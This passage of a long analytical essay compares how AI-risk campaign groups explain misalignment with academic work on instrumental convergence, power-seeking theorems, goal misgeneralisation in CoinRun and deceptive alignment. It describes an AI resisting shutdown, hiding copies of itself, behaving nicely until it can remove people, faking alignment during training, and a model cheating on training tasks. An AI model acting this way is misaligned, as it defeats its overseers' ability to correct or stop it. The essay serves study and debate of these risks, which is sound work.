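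Bales and colleagues reply more briefly that, historically, people have threatened large parts of humanity without first going through the moral self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect of a general intelligence. If general intelligence and dangerous goals occur together so often in people, it's hard to see why the combination would be unlikely in machines.

Häggström has the stronger argument on the narrow point, because an agent that can question its goal may still keep it. But he gives his paperclip maximiser a single fixed aim from the start. A system trained on human writing might have many half-formed aims, closer to the human flexibility that he attributes to confusion, and it is less clear what such a system would do on reflection. PauseAI doesn't need to settle this, because its argument requires only that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Its claim that an AI could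 have any goal is stronger than it needs and is open to an objection that the weaker claim mostly avoids.

### Three subgoals and the off switch

Instrumental convergence gets much fuller treatment. Bostrom claims that it holds for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" and discusses five subgoals: survival, keeping the same goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. PauseAI gives the technical name and covers three of these subgoals (resources, survival and keeping the same goals), with much the same reasons as Bostrom. It adds that an AI that needs more computers might hack other people's machines and later build its own. Premise 3 therefore counts as kept on PauseAI's page, which explains it better than any of the ControlAI texts compared above.

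PauseAI removed the qualifications. It says the tendency appears "given any high-level goal", where Bostrom wrote "a wide range". Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose goal is to do nothing, which would have little use for money. Bostrom's reason why an AI would try to survive applies to goals that extend into the future. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve a particular copy, as long as something with its goals survives. An agent might change its own goals to convince partners that it will honour a bargain. And without advanced technology, or among equally powerful rivals, it may find that further resources are not worth the effort of acquiring them.

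Yudkowsky and Soares are at least as alarmed as PauseAI, but on the If Anyone Builds It page they still stress the "almost" in "almost any goal". They think it quite possible for an AI to care deeply about people. Without "almost", a single counterexample refutes the sentence, and a reader who thinks of one may wrongly conclude that it also refutes the argument.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a more fundamental objection to the subgoal of keeping one's goals, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve them. On this view, an agent that abandons a goal makes no mistake by its own standards, because it no longer has that goal to fail at. Häggström's paperclip example offers a possible answer, since his AI compares the two futures before it changes anything, while it still wants paperclips. Even if no rule of rationality forbids the change, an agent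 that chooses actions by their predicted results would still tend to avoid it, and PauseAI's argument needs only that prediction about behaviour.

The survival subgoal raises the question most newcomers ask, which PauseAI uses as a heading: "Why can't we just turn it off if it's dangerous?" PauseAI concedes that people could turn off any AI that is not superintelligent. But a superintelligence, it says, would understand the world, predict how people respond, and perhaps "behave nicely until it is certain that it can get rid of you". This answer depends on superintelligence as well as the survival subgoal, because the subgoal only gives an AI a motive to resist shutdown, not the ability. It therefore gives readers who doubt that superintelligence is possible no reason to think the off switch would fail.

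PauseAI doesn't explain here how the system would put itself beyond reach, though elsewhere on the page it mentions hacking other computers and recruiting people through fake messages. The If Anyone Builds It page gives more detail. The AI might compress its code to run on fewer machines, hide copies of itself where nobody would look (such as a solar-powered trailer in a desert), and make itself impossible to stop without shutting down every computer on Earth.

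### How often would an agent choose to carry on?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) quotes Carlsmith as writing that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a more precise claim about which actions are best for most goals.

An agent can shut down, or it can carry on and then choose one of n other outcomes. It cares only about where it ends up. Someone assigns a reward to each of the n + 1 outcomes by drawing numbers at random, independently and from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. No outcome has an advantage over any other, so each has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of receiving the highest reward. Shutting down is best only if shutdown receives it. Carrying on is therefore best with probability

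1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

With one alternative to shutdown, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is 50 per cent. With three it is 75 per cent, and with 99 it is 99 per cent. The agent usually carries on because more of the outcomes it might want require it to keep running, not because it fears death or values survival.

On his website, TurnTrout, Turner illustrates the n = 2 case with an agent that can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. If the agent cares a lot about the future, waiting is best for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. If it cares only about the next step, waiting is best for half of them, because it compares the candy with the waiting itself.

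Turner and colleagues' theorems count the ways of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the outcomes, so they do not depend on independent draws. Suppose the four rewards in the n = 3 example are 10, 6, 3 and 1. They can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in only six of these, so carrying on is best in the other 18. "Most" in the theorems refers to counts of this kind. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour not running straight into a ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

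The results are not true by definition, either. Turner and colleagues built a small environment with uniformly random rewards in which one action leads to more power than another (0.75 against about 0.67 on their measure) but is the best choice only a third of the time. Seeking power can be a detour from a goal, and Turner observes that consumers earn money to spend it and don't keep accumulating it forever.

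The 75 per cent figure describes random draws, but developers choose what to reward in training. If they successfully train a system to value shutting down whenever an operator asks, its three alternatives don't matter. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the count would be a reasonable guide if we knew nothing about the reward function, but that we do know designers usually try to specify a good one. They also warn that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

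Turner later became more critical of the approach. He added a note to his explanation saying that it treats reward functions as if they specified an AI's goals, which he now considers a serious misconception. Reward changes the system during training but need not become its goal. Elsewhere on TurnTrout, he calls the focus on optimal behaviour a misleading way to think about alignment.

A defender can still save part of the idea. Training rules out goals that would have scored badly, but it may leave many others. If the system never faced a real choice about shutdown during training, the remaining goals may lead to different actions when it does, and the count of outcomes could apply to them. How much this helps the defender depends on how training selects among those goals. That is a question about inner alignment, and counting outcomes can't answer it.

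### From seeking power to catastrophe

In June 2026, the philosopher Thorstad argued in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe needs a stronger thesis than its defenders have established. Bostrom starts from the claim that power would help many agents achieve their goals, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization. From this, Bostrom infers that many agents are likely to pursue power (Goal Pursuit). But an AI could pursue some power harmlessly, as most people do. The case for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the thesis that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

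Thorstad illustrates the gaps with his own finances. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, partly, he thinks, because most people would find it unappealing even if they could succeed.

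He doesn't think Turner and colleagues' theorems close the gaps. One problem is that they are mainly about avoiding shutdown. They may explain why an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity would resist people who tried to stop it, but not why it would be trying to. "Power" in the theorems means the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek that too. He also takes from Gallow the point that getting rid of people doesn't obviously keep options open, since it leaves fewer agents to deal with.

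Thorstad also objects to counting outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In the earlier example, suppose Dreamland contains 97 possible outcomes and carrying on still leads to three. By the same formula, entering Dreamland is best for 97 per cent of random reward functions, which implies that developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Defenders will reply that an intelligent agent would see that the 97 outcomes are practically identical. But then the number of outcomes was never a good guide, and the fact that shutdown is only one of them does little to show that an agent would avoid it.

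PauseAI's simpler reason holds up better against this objection than the theorem does. An agent that has been switched off can do nothing more for its goal, however anyone divides up the outcomes. This reason applies only to agents whose goals require them to act later, but most goals a company would want an AI to have are of that kind.

Thorstad also objects that the possible rearrangements of an agent's rewards have no effect on what the agent does. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would be a mugger if the numbers were swapped, but he isn't one by luck, because his values came from his upbringing and character and not from a random draw between the two arrangements. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her greatly increases the number of arrangements under which he would harm her, without making him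 any more dangerous.

Thorstad is equally unpersuaded by informal arguments from misalignment. He argues that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but would hardly destroy humanity over it. This challenges PauseAI's claim that a superintelligence with a goal "even a little different from what we want" could have disastrous consequences. Thorstad also tested a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

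The best reply to Thorstad is that he doesn't rob the bank because he has other final goals, concerning people, that outweigh the money. People who worry about alignment doubt that an AI would have such goals. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can recognise the objection to mass tumours, but a person who knows that theft is wrong may still steal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne were answering a different critic, who thinks alignment may well succeed, but they combine the points needed to answer Thorstad. They argue that AI goals will conflict with human ones, that instrumental convergence then suggests AIs will seek power and self-preservation, and that existing alignment techniques have an uninspiring record.

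Bostrom gives a reason to expect the pursuit of power to go very far. Most people stop accumulating at some point because the gain is no longer worth the effort. A superintelligence with self-replicating machines might need so little effort to get more resources that even a tiny benefit would justify taking them. Even if it wanted only 32 paperclips, and maximised the probability of having made them, it could then use spare resources to check that there really were 32, and keep checking forever if it had nothing else to do. Thorstad asks whether a wide range of agents would behave like this, but one might be enough if nobody could stop it.

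This reply makes instrumental convergence a conditional claim. If a very powerful AI pursues open-ended goals and doesn't care enough about people to hold back, it will probably take what they need. Thorstad is right that the two theses do not by themselves establish that condition. Premise 4 has to establish it, and the phrase "most goals are bad news" conveys the danger but not how much the argument depends on that premise.

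### Animals, ants and natural selection

Before it mentions subgoals, PauseAI compares the danger from AI to what humans have done to other animals. It says that humans dominate the planet because they are its most intelligent species, and that this has been a disaster for other animals. People take over animals' habitats in pursuit of comfort, status, love and tasty food, not out of hatred.

The comparison shows that a more capable species can do enormous harm without malice, and unlike the paperclip maximiser, it describes something that has happened. It is also a stronger reply to Thorstad than PauseAI makes it. Many people care about animals, yet humans have kept destroying their habitats. A real but weak concern may fail to restrain a powerful agent, so an AI could be dangerous even if it cared somewhat about people.

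However, the harm to animals comes from one species with its own evolved motives. Humans need land and food, and much of what they accumulate beyond that is for comfort or status. A machine need not want any of these, so a sceptic can accept the history and deny that it is evidence about AI. Bostrom anticipated this objection. He grants that much human accumulation has social motives, but argues that a superintelligence without rivals would still want resources because advanced technology could use matter and energy for nearly any goal. PauseAI's claim about resources as a subgoal contains part of this argument, and the animal comparison only makes it vivid. The comparison is also imperfect because people build AI systems and can try to influence what they want, while animals had no part in designing humans.

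*The Race to AGI* names neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence, so ControlAI relies more heavily on its comparison of people to ants under a building site. The analogy conveys how small people's interests might look beside a much larger project. But contractors kill only the ants on one plot, which doesn't endanger ants as a whole. For the analogy to imply extinction, the building site would have to cover the Earth. The "godlike" abilities ControlAI describes would make that possible, but the analogy doesn't explain why an AI would want it.

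The ant analogy also leaves out that humans, unlike ants, might switch off the AI or build a rival to it, so a superintelligence could have reason to act against them deliberately. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. Someone who knows only the analogy might conclude that people would be safe if they kept clear of whatever the AI was building.

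Yudkowsky and Soares have an equally short comparison that comes closer to the theory. Drivers are heading for many different destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel. Unlike the ants comparison, this one includes the idea that different final goals can lead to the same intermediate step. But drivers fill their tanks, pay and leave, so the comparison doesn't explain why an AI would take all the fuel in the world. This is the gap Thorstad identified between wanting some power and seeking a catastrophic amount.

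PauseAI also uses evolution to argue that AI will develop self-preservation. It admits that AI models do not reproduce or mutate as animals do, but people copy the useful ones, alter them and discard the rest. PauseAI claims that evolution "is always selecting for things that are self-preserving", and predicts that if people keep trying variations, one model will eventually try to preserve itself and take over.

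The first part of this doesn't imply the second. If people do the selecting, models survive by being useful to people. Developers would have good reason to discard a model that visibly resisted shutdown, much as farmers don't breed from a bull that attacks them. Selection might favour self-preservation if it came with some ability that customers wanted, or if developers failed to catch the models that hid it. PauseAI mentions neither possibility on this part of the page.

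The remaining argument is about the number of attempts and does not depend on evolution. Suppose each new variant has one chance in a thousand of trying to preserve itself at people's expense, independently of the others. Among 5,000 variants, the chance that at least one will try is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. PauseAI is right that a small risk can become a near certainty if people take it often enough. But "A single rogue AI is all it takes" is true only if that AI is powerful enough to win. By PauseAI's own account, people could switch off any AI short of superintelligence, so the early attempts should fail, and developers could learn from them.

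## Inner alignment and the explanation that was left out

No AI company is trying to build a machine that would take the world's resources for itself. If a machine did so anyway, it must have ended up with a different goal from the one its developers intended. The developers may have rewarded the wrong thing, or they may have rewarded the right thing and the system still learned to pursue something else, which is a failure of inner alignment. Most campaign texts either assert that this second failure can happen without explaining it or don't mention it, so a reader can't see why a careful company with a good training objective would still be in danger.

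### How training picks a winner

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers in whatever direction would have raised its score. The algorithm uses only scores of the network's behavior, so it can't check what goal the network has.

Hubinger and colleagues express this in notation for a network that plans, meaning it searches possible courses of action for those that do best by some internal standard. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal standard the mesa-objective, written here as M. Developers train the network on the base objective, B.

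θ* = argmax over θ of E[B(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[M(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π for a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and E for an average over situations. The left-hand part means that training picks the numbers whose policy does best on B. The right-hand part means that the network follows whichever policy is best by its own standard, M. M affects the left-hand part only through the policy it produces. If two networks with different goals follow the same policy in every training situation, they get the same score, which leaves no basis for choosing between them in training.

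Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that developers reward the light. A network that values light and a network that values button presses will both press the button as often as they can. Because they behave identically, training doesn't favor one over the other, even though the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. A person studying the records could use that timing to work out that the light was what earned the reward.

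Hubinger and colleagues also describe cleaning robots that would all do well in training. A robot that values sweeping dusty floors will clean until it has the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. A robot that values having dust in its bag will clean until it finds a potted plant and can take the soil instead. A third robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and cleans because it wrongly believes that the dirt it picks up is destroyed. It will stop cleaning when it learns enough physics to correct that belief. This last case counts against the hope that smarter systems will be safer, because the robot behaved well only while it held a false belief.

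Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training might settle on the wrong goal, even when the right one scores just as well, because wrong goals often take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers her chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Similarly, a network whose goal is some convenient sign of success can use its computation on acting instead of on working out what success requires. This is a hypothesis, and it depends on the task, since the intended goal may sometimes be the simplest one available.

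Not every network has a goal in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in because somebody designed it to, but it does not search for ways to do so, and much the same is true of a program that labels photographs. Hubinger and colleagues thought developers might avoid the inner alignment problem altogether if they could prevent networks from becoming planners. That looked more promising in 2019 than it does now that companies compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

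### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses a simple video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents trained on some levels could play others. The character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and tries to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. A computer can generate as many levels as researchers want, so an agent can't succeed just by memorising a few of them.

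In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The agents received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents avoided enemies and obstacles as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

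The researchers wanted the agent to get the coin, and they correctly rewarded it for doing so. But moving right earned exactly as much reward in training and was apparently easier to learn. The boat-race program that went round in circles collecting points failed differently, because it scored well on a badly chosen objective. An agent that suffers goal misgeneralisation scores badly on the objective it was trained on, and Langosco and colleagues use this difference to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

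*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. That score is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin, because a coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, and a baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and it kept moving right past coins that it could have collected.

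"Go right" was also only a guess about what the agent had learned, since it might have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. So even in this small agent, two parts had learned different things from the same training, both of them wrong.

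In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in its way. This wasn't a mistake under the training reward, because rewarding yellow lines had never indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered. The network's own tendencies therefore determined its choice.

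The failure can also occur when the intended goal and the learned one don't coincide perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They rewarded it for opening chests, and each chest used up a key, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When they then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game chasing the pictures, in a corner of the screen, of keys it already had.

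The CoinRun failure was easy to fix. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents did much better on the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere. A maze agent that had learned to head for the top right corner was harder to correct, and kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. The original 100,000 CoinRun levels already varied in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

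CoinRun shows that an agent trained on the right reward can still learn to act skilfully towards the wrong end. Some writers treat it as proof that networks develop secret aims, though Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent could run right out of something like habit, without representing a goal or planning to achieve it. Their formal definition depends only on whether the agent's path looks more like that of something pursuing a goal than of something following a fixed rule. They could calculate this in a small grid world, where it correctly separated an agent heading for the wrong square from one that had got lost, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in anything larger. CoinRun also doesn't show how often a system trained on much of what people have written would learn the wrong goal.

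### More data of the same kind

It is natural to hope that more training would fix the problem. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a result from statistics to explain when it would. Imagine two solutions that a network might learn. One is simple but misaligned, and the other is complicated but does what the developers intended. The simple one fits the data slightly worse. In an idealised form of learning from n examples, the log-odds in favour of the simple solution are roughly

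(complexity gap) × log n − (accuracy gap) × n.

With a complexity gap of 10 and an accuracy gap of 0.01, for instance, the result after 1,000 examples is about 69 − 10 = 59, which strongly favours the simple solution. After 10,000 examples it is about 92 − 100 = −8, which favours the intended solution. More data helps here because the simple solution's small errors add up.

In CoinRun, going right never lost the agent any reward in training, so the accuracy gap was zero. The second term therefore disappears, while the first keeps growing with n. If the same logic applies, another million levels with the coin at the end would only have favored going right more strongly. Training on a small number of levels in which going right failed did help.

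The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the method companies use to train networks may not reach the solution it favours. The simple solution also need not be the dangerous one, since "be helpful" may be the shortest way to account for a huge number of helpful answers. The researchers suspect that human values are complicated enough for simpler and worse substitutes to exist, but they present this as a reason to study how data shapes a network's internal structure. They point out that most current alignment methods work by changing the network's training data, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which of several equally good solutions will result.

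In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. When the researchers told the model during training that such cheating was acceptable, it misbehaved less elsewhere. Cheating was rewarded in both cases, but the model seems to have learned different things about what sort of system it was. This supports the claim that the rewarded behaviour alone does not determine what a system learns. It is also mildly encouraging that a sentence of explanation made a difference, which it could not have done for an agent in CoinRun.

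### Behaving well for the wrong reason

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, and the researchers could see that something was wrong. Deceptive alignment would be harder to detect, because the system would behave well in order to keep its unintended goal.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot on a small grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and training can change the robot only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, training replaces its goal with A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, its goal stays the same and it can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that understands the rules will therefore go to A until training can no longer change it. With a thousand rounds after training, it would gain a thousand visits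 to B instead of one.

The robot in this example knows all the rules, which is a large assumption. Hubinger and colleagues set out three conditions that a real system would have to meet.

1. Its goal must extend beyond the next change that training makes to it.
2. It must understand that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea of what that objective is.
3. It must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training will stop or because it can do something to stop it.

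A system without a lasting goal has no reason to hide its real aim during training, so it will pursue that aim openly and training will correct it. Hubinger and colleagues admit that they don't know when training would produce a lasting goal. They think it is most likely when a task requires planning across episodes. Today's agents carry out long tasks, but a system can care about finishing a long task without caring what happens to its goals after the next round of training. A sceptic's best objection is that training may not produce a lasting goal.

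The requirement to understand training has become much easier to meet. In 2019 the paper had to use a hypothetical agent that forecast technology shares and came across facts about AI development in its data. A modern language model's training data includes many descriptions of how companies train such models. A system could also expect its training to end, since companies eventually release their models, and this expectation need not be correct. A system that wrongly believed training had ended might reveal itself while people could still respond.

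If a system met all three conditions, further training might not do much to correct its goal. While the system still sometimes acts on that goal, it scores worse than it could, and training keeps changing the goal. Once it imitates the intended behaviour perfectly, its goal no longer affects its score, so training does little to change it. Hubinger and colleagues say that the goal may then "crystallise". The same process could protect the right goal if a system learns what its developers want and comes to value it before it understands its own training. The researchers fear the opposite order, because networks may learn rough substitutes for the intended goal before they learn the goal itself. They also distinguish whether their conditions are possible from whether they are likely.

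### What PauseAI's readers get

PauseAI's main page has a short paragraph on alignment. In it, PauseAI says that people know how to make machines intelligent but not "how to get them to want what we want", and that they can't even tell "what goals the machines will pursue" once training is over. Coffey (2024) quoted this passage in a newsletter of 20 December 2024, and it was still on the page in February 2026.

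These sentences are good summaries of the inner problem. The second is almost exactly what a researcher could conclude from CoinRun, where several goals fit the training record and produced the same score. But PauseAI gives no reason for it, so a reader may suppose that developers haven't looked hard enough or that computers are mysterious. Premise 4 therefore counts as flattened on this page.

PauseAI does offer evidence, by linking to a video with "many examples of AI systems learning to want the wrong thing". It does not name the video or describe any of the examples, except to say that they can be "funny or cute". Whether they concern inner alignment depends on how the systems scored. If the systems did well on their objective by doing something silly, the objective was at fault. DeepMind (2020) calls this specification gaming, compares it to a student copying someone else's homework,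 and had collected about 60 cases. The boat race is one example, as are many of the other funny stories about AI. If the systems did badly on their own objective after something changed, as in CoinRun, the examples would support PauseAI's sentence about unknown goals. The phrase "want the wrong thing" covers both kinds of failure, so a reader who knows the boat example may conclude that the solution is to choose better rewards.

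An undated PauseAI flyer is even shorter. It calls controlling AI "an unsolved research problem" and leaves the argument to a footnote citing *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). Ngo and his colleagues argue that AGIs trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively to get more reward and acquire misaligned internal goals. The missing reasoning is in the paper, but few people who take a flyer in the street will read a conference paper.

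PauseAI's main page explains deceptive alignment better than one might expect. Its warning that an AI "might behave nicely" until it can get rid of people gives a motive and includes the idea of waiting for the threat to end. A determined reader could combine this with the page's point about preserving goals and get close to the example of the robot on the grid.

That reader would still not know where the unwanted goal came from or how it survived training. Training corrects what a system does, so it doesn't correct a goal that never shows in behaviour. Without that explanation, the obvious objection is that such a long process of correction would have removed the goal. The machine also seems to have been treacherous from the start, and PauseAI seems to have taken the idea from films.

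### ControlAI and the problem of values

The difficulties that ControlAI lists in *The Race to AGI* are about working out what people value and how to act on it. These difficulties are real, and probably easier to explain to a lawmaker than examples involving mazes. But even if philosophers and scientists solved all of them and wrote down a perfect objective, developers who trained a system on it and saw excellent scores would be as uncertain as before about what the system had learned to pursue.

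Other popular accounts left out the same explanation. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described AI as pursuing a goal that people provide through a reward function. A commenter objected that the situation was much worse, because even if people knew of a safe goal, they would have no idea how to build an AI that pursued it.

The omission matters because researchers have proposed ways to address the values problem. David Silver, one of the computer scientists behind AlphaGo, has suggested letting users report how satisfied they are and adjusting an AI's reward function accordingly. Someone who learned about alignment from ControlAI could reasonably think this would resolve much of the worry, since the system would keep learning what people value. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the plan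 won't work, and begins by distinguishing specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation. Better feedback improves the reward but doesn't guarantee that the system will adopt the reward as its goal.

ControlAI's comparison with companies and governments could have introduced the inner problem, because institutions have both outer and inner problems. A ministry may give an official a bad target, or a good target that she meets only because she wants a promotion. The second case is close to inner misalignment and needs no technical vocabulary, but *The Race to AGI* doesn't use this example.

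ControlAI's later explainer comes closer to the inner alignment problem. By contrasting growing an AI with programming one, it attributes the difficulty to the training process rather than to human disagreement about values. But it still doesn't explain why growing a system under close supervision would give it the wrong goals, when farmers grow crops quite reliably.

### MIRI's comparison with evolution

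A popular text can keep the idea, as MIRI's *The Problem* does. It explains that natural selection "designed" human brains for one simple objective, passing on genes, and that people ended up with other goals that used to go along with it. Our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food helped them eat well, but their descendants, with the same taste, invented junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on evolution in their 2025 book. The comparison conveys that a selection process can have an exact target and still produce minds that want something else, and that the difference may not appear until those minds gain new powers.

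The evolution analogy is better than the comparisons with ants and animals because it is about where goals come from. But Hubinger and colleagues, who used it before it appeared on MIRI's page, didn't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Developers can watch a model's behaviour, notice an unwanted tendency and correct it, whereas evolution had no way to correct a person's cravings within their lifetime. MIRI also concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

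Hubinger and colleagues point out another difference. Early humans had no way to find out about DNA. To care about their genes, they would have needed the concept built in from birth, which would have taken considerable resources, whereas they encountered food and pain directly. A language model's training data, by contrast, are full of information about what people want.

### "Today's models understand us and behave well"

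This difference leads to the strongest objection to premise 4, which most people can now make from experience. The old warnings were about literal-minded machines that would misunderstand a wish, but the AI assistants people have used for months understand wishes rather well. If someone asks an assistant to cut the household budget, it doesn't suggest giving up food. It also understands hints, asks sensible questions and usually declines to help with crimes.

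The theoretical version of the objection is that training on human writing changes which goals are easy to learn. Before anyone rewards a model for being helpful, it has already learned the concept of helpfulness from thousands of examples, so later training only has to connect its behaviour to that concept. By Hubinger and colleagues' own reasoning about simplicity, "do what this person wants" might be easier to learn than some strange substitute. Optimists add that models caught cheating on a programming task will often admit it when asked and agree that it was wrong.

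The objection also applies to a common argument for the fear. Hubinger and colleagues reason that if training can't distinguish many possible goals, there are many ways to be misaligned and few ways to be aligned, so most systems that score well will be misaligned. But the number of ways to reach an outcome doesn't determine its probability. For any finite set of CoinRun levels, vastly more policies succeed on those levels and fail on all others than succeed in general. Counting would suggest that the agent should have been helpless on a new level, and it wasn't. Training strongly favors some of the solutions that fit over others, and counting them doesn't show which. The objection resembles Thorstad's complaint about counting outcomes, and it is just as effective here. Langosco and colleagues avoid the mistake by saying that whether a system learns the wrong goal depends mostly on the built-in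 tendencies of the network and the training method.

The best reply begins with the point that a model's understanding of what people want is no evidence about its goals, because an aligned system and a deceptive one would both need that understanding. The robot on the grid had to know that its developers wanted corner A before it could pretend to want the same. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system that adopts the intended objective from one that only has an accurate description of it. An assistant that can explain why users would dislike an action could be either kind.

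Good behaviour is evidence about only a limited range of situations. MIRI compares relying on it to judging whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. So far every assistant has worked among people who could correct it, retrain it or switch it off. Under those conditions, the goals "do what people want" and "do what people want while they are in charge" lead to the same actions, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did for 100,000 levels.

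CoinRun also suggests why this ambiguity is so hard to remove. The researchers fixed their agent by moving the coin in one training level out of fifty. The equivalent for a superintelligence would be to give it a real opportunity to take control in some of its training and correct it if it accepted, which nobody can do safely. Developers can stage a fake opportunity, but a very capable system may recognise that it is fake and learn to behave well only in tests. Laboratory tests of scheming and blackmail use staged situations like this to try to find out how current models act.

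The reply shows only that good behaviour under supervision can't settle whether a superintelligence would turn on people. The model may really have learned to care about what people want. MIRI goes further and claims that training is "far more likely" to produce unpredictable substitutes than the intended goal, but neither CoinRun nor the formula about simplicity supports so strong a claim for language models. The theory also becomes impossible to refute if bad behaviour is taken to show misalignment and good behaviour to show deception. Researchers can avoid this by looking separately for the conditions that deception needs, especially a goal that outlasts training, and lowering their estimate of the risk if careful searches don't find them.

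The everyday good behaviour of AI assistants should also carry some weight. If training usually produced crude substitutes for the intended goal, such as "go right" instead of "get the coin", assistants that meet millions of unfamiliar requests would presumably pursue the wrong goal more often and in stranger ways. Their record makes the CoinRun type of failure look less likely in ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence against deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned assistant would have the same record.

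One activist text that attempts an answer is the script for *What if AI just keeps getting smarter*, the Rational Animations video made with ControlAI's founder. It grants that assistants usually resist requests such as explaining how to make bombs, though "they're not that resistant". It says that people have only been trying to control things weaker than themselves, "where we can catch when they try to lie to us". In a few seconds, this gives viewers the essential point that success with weak systems may not carry over to strong ones.

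But a viewer who repeats it to a sceptical friend will soon be asked why a system that was rewarded for honesty throughout training would try to lie. Neither PauseAI's main page nor *The Race to AGI* answers that. Someone who knew about the coin could reply that training rewarded honest answers, and that a system may have learned either to value honesty or to give honest answers only when people can check them.

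## Opacity and the phrase "grown, not built"

One way to find out whether an assistant values honesty, or is honest only when people can check, would be to look inside it. That often works with ordinary software. A programmer can write a line of code that sends every email containing "free money" to the spam folder, and someone else can read that line years later. A neural network that learned to filter spam from examples has no such line. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which the training algorithm set and no person wrote.

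Developers can see all of these weights, and some companies publish theirs, so opacity has nothing to do with secrecy. The trouble is that a weight has no meaning by itself. Each unit in the network, or neuron, multiplies the signals it receives by its weights and adds up the results. In a simple design, it then passes on the total, z, if z is positive, and passes on zero otherwise. Someone could double every weight leading into such a neuron and halve every weight leading out of it, and the network would behave exactly as before, because

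½ × max(0, 2z) = max(0, z).

A weight of 0.3 could have the same effect as a weight of 0.6. To work out what a weight contributes, a reader would have to know what the neurons it connects respond to, and that depends on other weights, of which a large language model has billions.

### The phrase and its variants

ControlAI shortens all this to "AI is grown, not built". García Martínez recommends the line for briefing lawmakers, citing pages 16 to 18 of *The Compendium*. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in November 2024, Leahy said "grown, not written", and described starting with a huge pile of data and growing a program on top of it. In *The Race to AGI*, ControlAI writes that developers feed AIs data and let them "evolve in response", and that this path leads to "increasingly intelligent yet opaque AIs". Yudkowsky and Soares called the second chapter of their 2025 book "Grown, Not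 Crafted". An article about the book in Lawfare, a law and national security website, presents this as one of the core sources of danger in their account.

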